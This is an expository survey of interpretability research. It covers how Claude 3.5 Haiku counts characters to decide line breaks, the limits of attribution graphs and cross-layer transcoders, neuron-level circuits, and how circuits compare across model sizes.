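Plans are easier to verify in small networks trained to play games, because the rules determine which moves are possible and what each one does. Ma and Rui cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead, and Nainani and colleagues cite similar research on Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Researchers can work out a good sequence of moves independently, then check whether the network represents the later moves before it makes the first one. They can also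 choose positions where the first move makes sense only because of a later one, such as giving up a chess piece to force checkmate. If disrupting the representation of the later move stops the network from making the first, that is strong evidence of backward planning. Researchers have no such standard for a couplet, because many endings are acceptable and most opening words suit several of them.

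## Counting characters to decide where a line breaks

Researchers can check line breaking much more exactly than rhyme, because a fixed width determines where each line must break, while a couplet has many acceptable endings. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. They started from an attribution graph with many features and ended with a description in terms of a few quantities, each of which varies along a curve. This compact description comes from a production model, which weakens a simple contrast between clean small models and messy large ones.

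### Why the model has to count

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line length. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to judge whether the next word fits on the line. A person can see the margin, but a model receives only tokens, which vary in length. Counting the space before each word, "a" takes two characters and "engineers" ten, so the number of tokens is only a rough guide to the length of a line.

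The main example limits each line to 50 characters. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". In a matching prompt, the atomic number is 50, so the next word is "tin".

| | "aluminum" | "tin" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the line so far | 42 | 42 |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 |
| Length of the next word with its space | 9 | 4 |
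| Where the line would end | 51 | 46 |
| Correct next token | Line break | "tin" |

The prompt doesn't include the maximum line width. Each earlier line gives a lower bound, because its last word fitted, and an upper bound, because the next word did not. Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku usually broke lines in the right places by the third line.

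### The count as a position on a curve

Two features that are active at "called" respond to character counts of roughly 35–55 and 45–65. The researchers looked for similar features and found ten in all, in layers 1 and 2. Their ranges overlap and become wider further along the line, and two or three features are usually active at once. Their relative activity gives a finer estimate than any one could alone. If one feature peaked at 45 and the next at 55, equal activity would suggest a count of about 50.

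This pattern suggested that the features were approximating something continuous. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. This curve is a manifold, a smooth shape within the much larger space of possible activations, and a single number, the count, specifies any point on it. Combinations of the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature.

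A curve is a compromise between two simpler designs. With 150 perpendicular directions, the model could separate the counts perfectly but would use up much of the residual stream. With one direction, it would have to place the counts close together or use very large activations for the later ones. On a curve that bends through six dimensions, neighbouring counts have similar representations and distant ones are easy to tell apart.

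A linear probe could predict the count almost perfectly. To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers intervened on it. When they removed the curve's dimensions at one early layer, the loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. They compared this with removing random dimensions. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt from 42 to other values $c$, by replacing one average with another:

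$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here $a$ is the activation at "called" and $\mu_c$ is the average activation for a count of $c$. They made a matching change at the previous token and repeated both changes in three neighbouring layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

### How attention heads build the count

Each token's embedding contains information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a character count, and they affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do. Five heads in layer 0 give a good estimate, and heads in layer 1 refine it.

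Early in a line, each head attends only to the last line break, its default target. After a certain number of tokens, it starts to spread its attention over recent tokens, so the attention left on the line break indicates roughly how long the line is so far. One head makes this switch after about four tokens, and before then its output favours counts of 5–20 characters. Once it no longer attends to the line break at all, the line must be about eight tokens long. Tokens average about five characters, so the output then favours counts around 40. The head lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

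Other heads switch at different points. In layer 0, each head's output varies along an almost straight line, and only the sum of the outputs is curved. The heads therefore produce the compact curve together, and Gurnee and colleagues describe this distributed computation as the most complicated mechanism in their study. The result is also imprecise, since probes trained to read the count after layer 1 were typically off by about five characters.

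### Comparing the count with the line width

The token for each line break encodes the length of the line it ends, on a curve similar to the one for the current line's character count. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the two. Their QK weights rotate the curves so that a count of $i$ best matches a line length slightly greater than $i$. The heads therefore attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

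If both curves were simple circles, the match between count $i$ and width $k$ would be

$$\cos\left(\omega(k - i - \epsilon)\right)$$

where $\omega$ is the angle per character and $\epsilon$ is the head's offset. The match depends only on $k - i$, the number of characters remaining, so one head can work for any line width. The toy model for modular addition scores its candidate answers in a similar way. The curves in Haiku are more complicated than circles, but rotation still slides one along the other.

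This comparison would fail if the model stored the character count and the line width as single numbers, because an attention score would then multiply them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give 2,100, and so do a count of 21 and a width of 100, although 8 characters remain in the first case and 79 in the second.

The weights support this account. In the residual stream, the vectors for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. After a boundary head's QK weights transform them, the best-matching pairs reach almost 1. A random head from the same layer produces almost no pattern.

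A single boundary head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range. Their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions that separates all the relevant values. Removing these two dimensions mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, and changing the value they represented altered the decision in the "aluminum" prompt.

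### Adding the length of the next word

Haiku also has to predict the next word before it can determine whether that word fits. In the attribution graph, a feature that promotes "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching boundary both feed into a late feature that is active when the next word would be too long for the line. This late feature, the most influential in the graph, raises the logit of the line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features lower the logit of the line break when the next word only just fits.

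Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions, which makes it easy to decide whether to break the line. Comparing two numbers needs only a weighted sum and a threshold, while computing exact totals in addition needs lookup-table features. Gurnee and colleagues tested a flat boundary between breaking and not breaking on real text. It gave a randomly chosen line break a higher score than a randomly chosen other position about 91% of the time. Some of the errors came from Haiku's wrong predictions of the next word. How the model handles words made of several tokens is still unknown.

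### Inputs that disrupt the count

If the counting heads rely on finding the last line break, another token they attend to should disrupt the count. Some of these heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes. The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length. The heads then attended partly to the inserted characters, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

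The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. The original probability of a line break was 0.79. Most pairs lowered it moderately, and the line break remained the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly ones related to code or used as separators, lowered it much more. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to lower its probability more. This is useful evidence because the researchers derived the "@@" test from what the heads do, and ordinary wrapped text would not have revealed the weakness.

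### Many features, one variable

Attribution graphs represent each range of a quantity as a separate node. Ten features for the character count and, say, ten for the line width give 100 possible pairs, while the geometric account uses only two curves and a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of understanding the fragmented version a "complexity tax". A graph with dozens of nodes may therefore describe a simple computation.

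The researchers still needed the graph to find the simpler account. They had first tried probes and activation patching without it and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they hadn't separated the line width from the current count or expected to find the width only at line breaks. But the graph holds attention patterns fixed, so to find the boundary heads they used an additional method that divides an attention score among pairs of features. The most important pair was a feature for a previous line of 40–60 characters and one for a current count of 35–50.

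Feature dictionaries of three sizes learned very similar ranges for the character count, so the division into features isn't arbitrary. However, some features also depended on the line width.

### Line breaking in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found curves similar to Haiku's in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, where three dimensions usually captured at least 94% of the variation. Size was a poor guide to performance. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of line breaks correctly, compared with 19.7% for the much larger GPT-2 XL, probably because their training data differed. The count was clearest in layers 3 to 18, later than in Haiku. This evidence is only correlational.

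Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened on the curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the curve's three main dimensions greatly increased the model's errors, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained a small set of added weights to move the model's activations towards an ideal helix, without training on the correct line breaks. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

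However, copying just the improved helix back into the original model only reduced the error to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside the helix. The same thing happened with questions about months. Training on ideal circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the circles alone raised it only to 37.3%. A simple curve can be a good target for training and still leave out much of what determines the model's performance.

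There is also evidence that the separate pieces are not an artifact of the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined eight features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B that each peak at a particular position in the line. Seven of them closely followed the activity of a single neuron, so in that model the MLP itself divides the curve into ranges. This may not apply to Haiku's early layers, where attention does most of the counting.

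### Beyond line breaks

Models also have to track how much of a sentence or string is left. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 responded more strongly as the end approached. The same heads operate when the model has to infer the length, as when a prompt contains several random strings of equal length.

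In one experiment, the researchers gave the model two complete strings of 30 to 50 characters and the start of another. They replaced the activations at the end of each complete string with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the unfinished string would end near the shorter length. Inside the heads, target lengths and current positions lie on curves that line up when the two are equal, much like the curves in Haiku. Probes based on these heads also picked out DNA sequences, tables drawn in plain text and tweets quoted in news articles.

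Models also use curves to represent quantities other than length. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves or curved surfaces for years, weekdays, colours and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving activations gradually from one weekday to the next changed the model's output smoothly. Sparse autoencoders split these shapes among many partly redundant features. Some of the features for years responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

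It is difficult to work out which features belong to the same curve. Their output vectors are often dissimilar, so grouping features by similarity failed. Grouping them by when they are active worked better and revealed an unexpected scale for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method unreliable because some features respond to more than one thing. Researchers who merge features into supernodes may face the same problem.

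The geometric approach is easiest when researchers already know which quantity to look for and can vary it systematically. A character count meets both conditions, but much of what a language model does has no obvious scale. Even in the line-breaking study, the researchers used only features to describe how Haiku arrives at the word "aluminum".

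## How much of the complexity comes from the method

An attribution graph depends on both the model and the tool researchers use to build it, so some of its parts may come from the tool. For example, the line-breaking study reduced many of Haiku's features to a few curves, and three methods gave three different accounts of how GPT-2 small compares years. The tool also leaves things out, because it merges some steps, shows only active features and takes attention patterns as given. A graph can therefore look more or less complicated than the computation it describes.

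### How closely the replacement models fit

A replacement model swaps the original's MLP layers for transcoder features, so its fit limits how much a graph can explain. Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement for their research model 18L, using the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They kept only prompts that 18L completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy ones. The 50% figure applies only to 18L.

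Reconstruction error is the mismatch between a model's real MLP outputs and the transcoder's approximation of them. The normalised error was about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features. Haiku's graphs therefore probably leave more of the computation unexplained.

The researchers also tested whether the features interact as the graph implies, which neither figure shows. They removed features from the original model and measured how later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. A graph is a fair guide to which features affect one another most, but the rank correlation doesn't measure how well the graph predicts the sizes of the effects.

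A stricter test compared the effects of the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over later layers, where the directions gradually diverged and the sizes became badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause, since the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the local replacement model does not. Links between nearby layers are therefore better supported than links that span most of the model.

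The published interventions also show larger effects than a random sample would, because Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers for each supernode and reported the one with the largest effect.

Easily labeled features don't show whether the complexity comes from the model or the method. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and concluded that one often cannot tell from the usual average scores whether features reflect learned computation. Interventions on the original model give better evidence.

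### Where a trace runs into error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of error nodes, which stand for what the transcoder missed. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence on the output that starts at the prompt instead of at an error node.

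| Transcoders used for the same prompt | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer and per-layer graphs are almost equally complete at each step, but the cross-layer graph loses track of much less influence over a full path. Its shorter paths probably explain most of this difference. If 80% of the input at every step came from features, 64% of the influence would remain traceable after two steps and only 41% after four. In a separate comparison, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

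Error nodes sometimes make a graph uninformative. In one example, a user asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for a program that searches for passwords. Haiku refused, but the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had presumably seen little text of this kind. Readers therefore cannot infer from the graph's lack of visible structure how complicated the refusal was.

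### One concept spread over many features

Transcoders can also add nodes by dividing a concept into narrower ones, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Larger transcoders had less general features.

The number of features in a graph therefore depends partly on the size of the transcoder. It also becomes harder to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism, because a dozen graphs for "during" could each contain a different set of nodes even if the model does the same thing every time. A circuit for a whole task avoids this problem because researchers look for components that matter across many prompts.

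Feature splitting can also leave gaps in what a general feature covers. A transcoder might learn separate features for New York and Los Angeles, along with a general one for American cities that is inactive on those two. This is called feature absorption. Anyone who labels the general feature "American cities" will misread a graph that lacks it.

Some of the divisions may be real, since a model could have different reasons for writing "during" in different contexts. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most of the line-position features they examined in Gemma followed single neurons, which shows that a model can divide a quantity by itself. The test on twelve prompts cannot distinguish real divisions from artefacts of the method.

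The pruning threshold has an even more direct effect on size. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four settings:

| Share of influence on the output kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The largest graph has nearly nine times as many nodes as the smallest, though the model and the prompt are the same. A node count means little unless we also know how much of the model's behaviour the nodes explain.

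Grouping features into supernodes reduces the count again. The simplified diagrams for Haiku also omit parts that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a mathematics problem. The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour each diagram explains, whereas Wang and colleagues reported that their name circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name, though that score has its own problems. A diagram with six boxes could therefore look as simple as a small-model circuit while explaining much less of the behaviour.

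### Connections that never carry anything

One way to move from graphs of single prompts to a circuit for all prompts is to use the weights between features, which do not change with the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the virtual weight $V_{st}$ from feature $s$ to feature $t$ the same way as the linear weight of an edge in a graph, but leave out the paths through attention heads. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. This interference makes the network's connections look far more complicated than its behaviour. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games were to features with no clear link to games.

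The researchers reduced the interference by multiplying each weight by the source's average activation at times when the target is active:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose one connection has a weight of 0.5 but its two features are never active together, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a source that averages 3 when the target is active. The adjusted values are 0 and 0.3, so the connection with the smaller weight ranks higher. For the games feature, many more of the top connections made sense after this adjustment.

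The adjustment has two drawbacks. It sometimes ranks connections with extremely small weights highly, so the ranking mostly reflects which features occur together. It also removes inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never occur together and their connection gets a value of zero, however important it is.

### Hidden inhibition

Attribution graphs show only active features, so they miss inhibition. A model's answer can depend on a feature that stayed inactive because something suppressed it.

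Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, so a graph for that prompt leaves them out by default. Researchers found the mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and including any feature that was active on either. Ameisen and colleagues expect such prompt pairs to be important in future work, but researchers can't write a pair without some idea of what to compare.

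Path patching compares pairs of prompts from the start, which helped Wang and colleagues find the heads that steer GPT-2 small away from the repeated name. An attribution graph of Haiku could omit a similar mechanism without showing that anything is missing.

### Steps that cross-layer features remove

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) make graphs simpler by design. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path containing only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced them with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers. If the model was only repeating and amplifying "Copenhagen", the simpler graph loses little of interest.

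The per-layer graph also showed the Copenhagen features activating a feature for Denmark, after which features for the city and the country reinforced one another over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

A toy model shows how this can happen even when the CLT reproduces every output perfectly. Researchers set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true and −1 for false. The model has two MLP layers and works in two steps:

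$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$
$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The neurons $e$ to $h$ are in the first layer and $i$ is in the second. If $a$ and $c$ are true while $b$ and $d$ are false, then $e$ and $g$ equal 1 and $f$ and $h$ equal 0. Their sum is 2, so $i$ equals 1. If $c$ and $d$ are the same, $g$ and $h$ are both 0 and the sum is at most 1, so $i$ equals 0.

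The researchers then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it used eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each activate for one of the four combinations that make the whole expression true. A single feature can do this because, for example, $a-b+c-d$ equals 4 for the combination above and at most 2 for any other. The feature writes the correct values for both layers at once. The other four handle cases in which one of the XORs is false.

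The CLT has therefore turned a two-step computation into a lookup table. Setting $e$ to 0 in the example lowers the original model's sum to 1 and changes its output to 0. In the CLT, however, the output comes straight from the inputs, so changing $e$ should have no effect. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs, but they can't skip the step because their first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

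### Why training favours the shortcut

The loss function rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, with no term for following the original steps. Once a feature is active, letting it write to another layer costs little. The sparsity penalty described earlier depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together. Suppose each vector has length 1, the activation is 1 and the constant $c$ in the penalty is 1:

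| Way to write to two layers | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Two features, one for each layer | $2\tanh(1) = 1.52$ |
| One feature that writes to both | $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) = 0.89$ |

The lookup table needs a separate feature for each combination, but the penalty applies only to features active on a given input, so storing more features does not increase the penalty.

The same researchers found signs of this problem in language models too, although it should be limited there because a table that can cover 16 inputs can't cover every possible piece of text. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the top output came from the first two layers, whereas the per-layer transcoders' contributions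 built up steadily with depth.

This evidence is indirect. Merging a chain of repeated features, as in the Copenhagen example, also moves activity to earlier layers, and nobody knows the true circuits of these models well enough to say how much of the shift is distortion. But possible distortion affects how to read the Dallas graph. The swap that made Haiku answer "Sacramento" supports the route through "Texas". The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" has not been tested separately in that way, so it could be a real shortcut or a path through intermediate steps that the CLT has collapsed into one.

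### What frozen attention leaves out

The largest omission concerns attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model should continue with "Sally". Researchers showed in 2021 that even a two-layer transformer with no MLPs can do this with induction heads, which find "Sally" because it followed the first "Aunt".

The attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues built for Haiku on this prompt has edges from features for "Sally" to features that promote "Sally", and to the output itself. These edges show that information moved from the earlier "Sally", but not why a head attended there. The older method does explain this, which is the interesting part of the computation. The production model's graph looks simpler here than the small model's circuit only because of the method.

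The omission matters more when nobody can guess the mechanism. In another example, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, choosing "(B) 1945" over 1776 and 1865. The graph attributes the answer "B" mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that are active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they are important. How these features direct attention to the right letter is still partly conjecture.

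### Progress on tracing attention

A head's attention score has a form that researchers can divide into parts. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position doing the attending and $x_k$ is the one at a possible target, the score before normalisation is

$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(d_i^{T} W_{QK}\, d_j\right)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the two positions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the vectors those features add to the stream. Each term corresponds to a pair of features. In the Sally example, a large term should pair a feature for "Aunt" at the end of the prompt with a feature at "Sally" that represents following "Aunt".

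The number of terms grows quickly, since 100 features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs. Several heads may also contribute to the same function, in which case no single head's score is enough to explain it. A token with a high score attracts attention only if other tokens score lower, so a full explanation also has to cover their scores.

Ameisen and colleagues described this approach as a future direction in March 2025. By October, Gurnee and colleagues had used it on Haiku to find the heads that compare the current line with the line width.

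Other researchers have changed the model to make attention easier to follow. Draye and colleagues fine-tuned models to use fewer links between tokens, and Gao and colleagues trained sparse-weight models whose circuits include queries and keys. Neither approach shows what attention does in an unmodified production model.

All of these methods add parts to the explanation. But a graph with frozen attention doesn't explain how the model selects which tokens to attend to, so it understates the complexity of any behaviour that depends on that selection, including much of what GPT-2 small's name circuit does.

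### Neurons as the units

Tracing the model's own neurons would avoid any of these distortions that transcoders cause. It leaves no reconstruction error, so the graph needs no error nodes for the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features on all their measures, but they set weakly active neurons to zero in that comparison. Arora and colleagues point out that the published results did not include a simpler comparison that used the same tracing method but kept all the neurons.

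One test used subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Earlier comparisons had treated each number in an MLP's output as a neuron, but the layer has already mixed its neurons' activations together by that point, so there is no reason for each number to have its own meaning. Using the activations from before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

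Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients, the usual method for estimating a neuron's importance, with RelP. Integrated gradients averages the output's sensitivity to a neuron over several intermediate activations. RelP needs only one backward pass and freezes the nonlinear parts of the model, much as an attribution graph does. They tested the selected neurons in the original model, with the other neurons set to their average activations, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons nearly eliminated the behaviour, so there was little sign that the rest of the model contained an unused backup. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about the same size.

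The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. The quotation-mark circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model has nine connections, though the tasks and tests differ. An ordinary model can therefore use few neurons for a task and still connect them densely.

### The capital circuit in neurons

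Arora and colleagues then traced 50 questions about state capitals in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. For the question about Dallas, their method automatically selected 257 neurons. They manually picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku with a CLT.

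This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers already knew which groups to look for and had 257 neurons to choose from. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un".

Interventions provide stronger evidence. For each group, the researchers multiplied the activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen to show the group's effect. This changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state", and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The two-step route also appears in a different model with different units, so it is not just a product of transcoders.

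The circuit is no simpler when described in neurons, though. The 23 chosen neurons are less than a tenth of those the method selected, and Arora and colleagues say that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their method also freezes attention patterns, so, like a CLT graph, it can't explain how those patterns form.

### Easier labels, but not shorter circuits

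In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata was more optimistic about interpreting individual neurons. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay's estimates for Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In a preliminary audit, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata also found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in the older GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

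Better tools and a broader idea of what counts as one job explain some of this rise. One neuron described in the essay first detected "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and treats the later meanings as extensions of one job, but someone else could count them as separate. thezvi warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because they come from different models and tests.

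This objection applies less to Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), because Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output. They rarely found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once, so a neuron can have several meanings across all text and still have only one on a particular prompt. This is encouraging for attribution graphs, which each cover a single prompt.

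Neither result shows that the circuits are small, because both concern the meaning of each unit, while a circuit's size depends on how many units take part and how they are connected. Cammarata also argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons. These should be easier to label, but a computation may need more of them, just as a larger transcoder divides a concept among more features. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted by Hindustan Times, raises the related worry that a neuron with a harmless meaning could do something quite different in combination with others.

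The data for testing this are becoming easier to get. Neuronpedia, which publishes descriptions of model components, announced in *The Residual Stream* (November 2026) that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

### Which examples researchers choose

The published cases are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues report that, in their own judgement, their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The known graphs of Haiku therefore come mostly from the more readable part of its behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues also focused on prompts where attention was not the most interesting part of the computation, and found many others where their graphs were essentially useless.

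The remaining three-quarters of the graphs are hard to interpret. A graph can fail because of error nodes or because the important steps happened in attention, and either could happen even when the underlying computation is simple. It can also fail because the model combines too many weak influences for anyone to summarise. The overall success rate does not show how often each of these causes occurs.

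Research on small models has a similar bias. Modular addition has exact rules and a complete list of possible inputs, which makes it unusually easy to analyse. Gao and colleagues chose three of their 20 tasks for detailed study because the circuits looked simple, and the study of the name circuit in GPT-2 small began with sentences from 15 fixed templates. Results were messier for altered sentences in GPT-2 small and for the many modular-addition networks without clearly circular embeddings.

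Both sets of examples therefore probably look simpler than a random sample from the same models would. The selection may be stronger for one set than the other, so the gap in complexity between the published examples could be larger or smaller than the true gap. Researchers could measure the true gap by drawing prompts at random, applying one method to models of different sizes, and comparing how many units it takes to explain the same share of each model's behaviour.

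## What carries over from small models to large ones

The seven cases differ in what researchers explained, which parts they counted and how they tested the result.

| Case | What the account explains | Units | Pathways | Strongest test | Share of behaviour covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (toy model) | The whole task | Waves in the weights and neurons | Five frequencies | Removing any one frequency greatly raises the loss | 95% of the variation in the logits |
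| Choosing a name (GPT-2 small) | A task, on 15 sentence templates | 26 attention heads | One main route, plus backup and negative heads | Replacing all other heads with their averages | 87% of the preference for the right name |
| Closing a quotation (weight-sparse model) | A task | 12 neurons and channels | One | Fixing all other nodes at their averages | Almost all |
| Two-digit addition (Haiku) | One prompt, with features checked on 10,000 sums | Transcoder features | Rough size, last digit and one of intermediate precision | Suppressing a last digit leaves the rough size mostly intact | Not measured |
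| Capital of the state containing Dallas (Haiku) | One prompt | Transcoder features | A two-step route and a shortcut | Swapping Texas for California gives "Sacramento" | Not measured |
| Rhyming couplet (Haiku) | One couplet | Transcoder features | Two candidate words, plus features for sounds | Injected words end the line in 70% of cases | Not measured |
| Line breaking (Haiku) | A task, starting from one prompt | Features, then curves and attention heads | Several heads for each quantity | Changing the count changes whether the line breaks | Scores real breaks above other positions 91% of the time |

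All but one of these cases involve partial computations that run in parallel. The exception is the quotation-mark circuit, from a model that OpenAI trained to have few connections. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways on almost every prompt they investigated, some cooperating and some competing. Small models also have parallel pathways, so the number of pathways does not cleanly distinguish small models from large ones.

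The evidence for the small-model circuits differs from the evidence for the Haiku ones. In the small models, researchers disabled or removed everything outside the circuit and measured how well the circuit performed alone. In the first three Haiku cases, researchers changed one group of features and checked whether the output changed as predicted. This test can show that a pathway matters, but not how much of the answer comes from other pathways. A fair comparison requires applying the same method to models of several sizes.

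### The same tasks in models of different sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits across Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at up to 154 points during training. The four tasks were choosing between two names, comparing years, matching a pronoun to a name's gender, and matching a verb to its subject.

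For each model, the importance of every connection between attention heads and MLPs was estimated using gradients. The next step was to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when the rest of the model received activations from an altered sentence.

All the models except the smallest ended up about equally good at the tasks and learned them after similar amounts of text. For example, name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens regardless of model size. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned the name task at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter one.

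To test whether the algorithm stayed the same, the researchers worked out the name circuit in the 160-million-parameter model and scored each of its steps. For the step in which S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, they divided the effect of disabling that route by the effect of disabling every earlier head's route to the name movers. Scores were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed stable through the rest of training.

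The heads that carried out the steps were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while the model went on doing the task. That model also lacked the duplicate-token heads that larger ones had. Heads that lower the logits of names already in the text reduce the correct name's logit in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they mostly reduce the wrong name's. The steps therefore carry over to other models better than the specific heads do.

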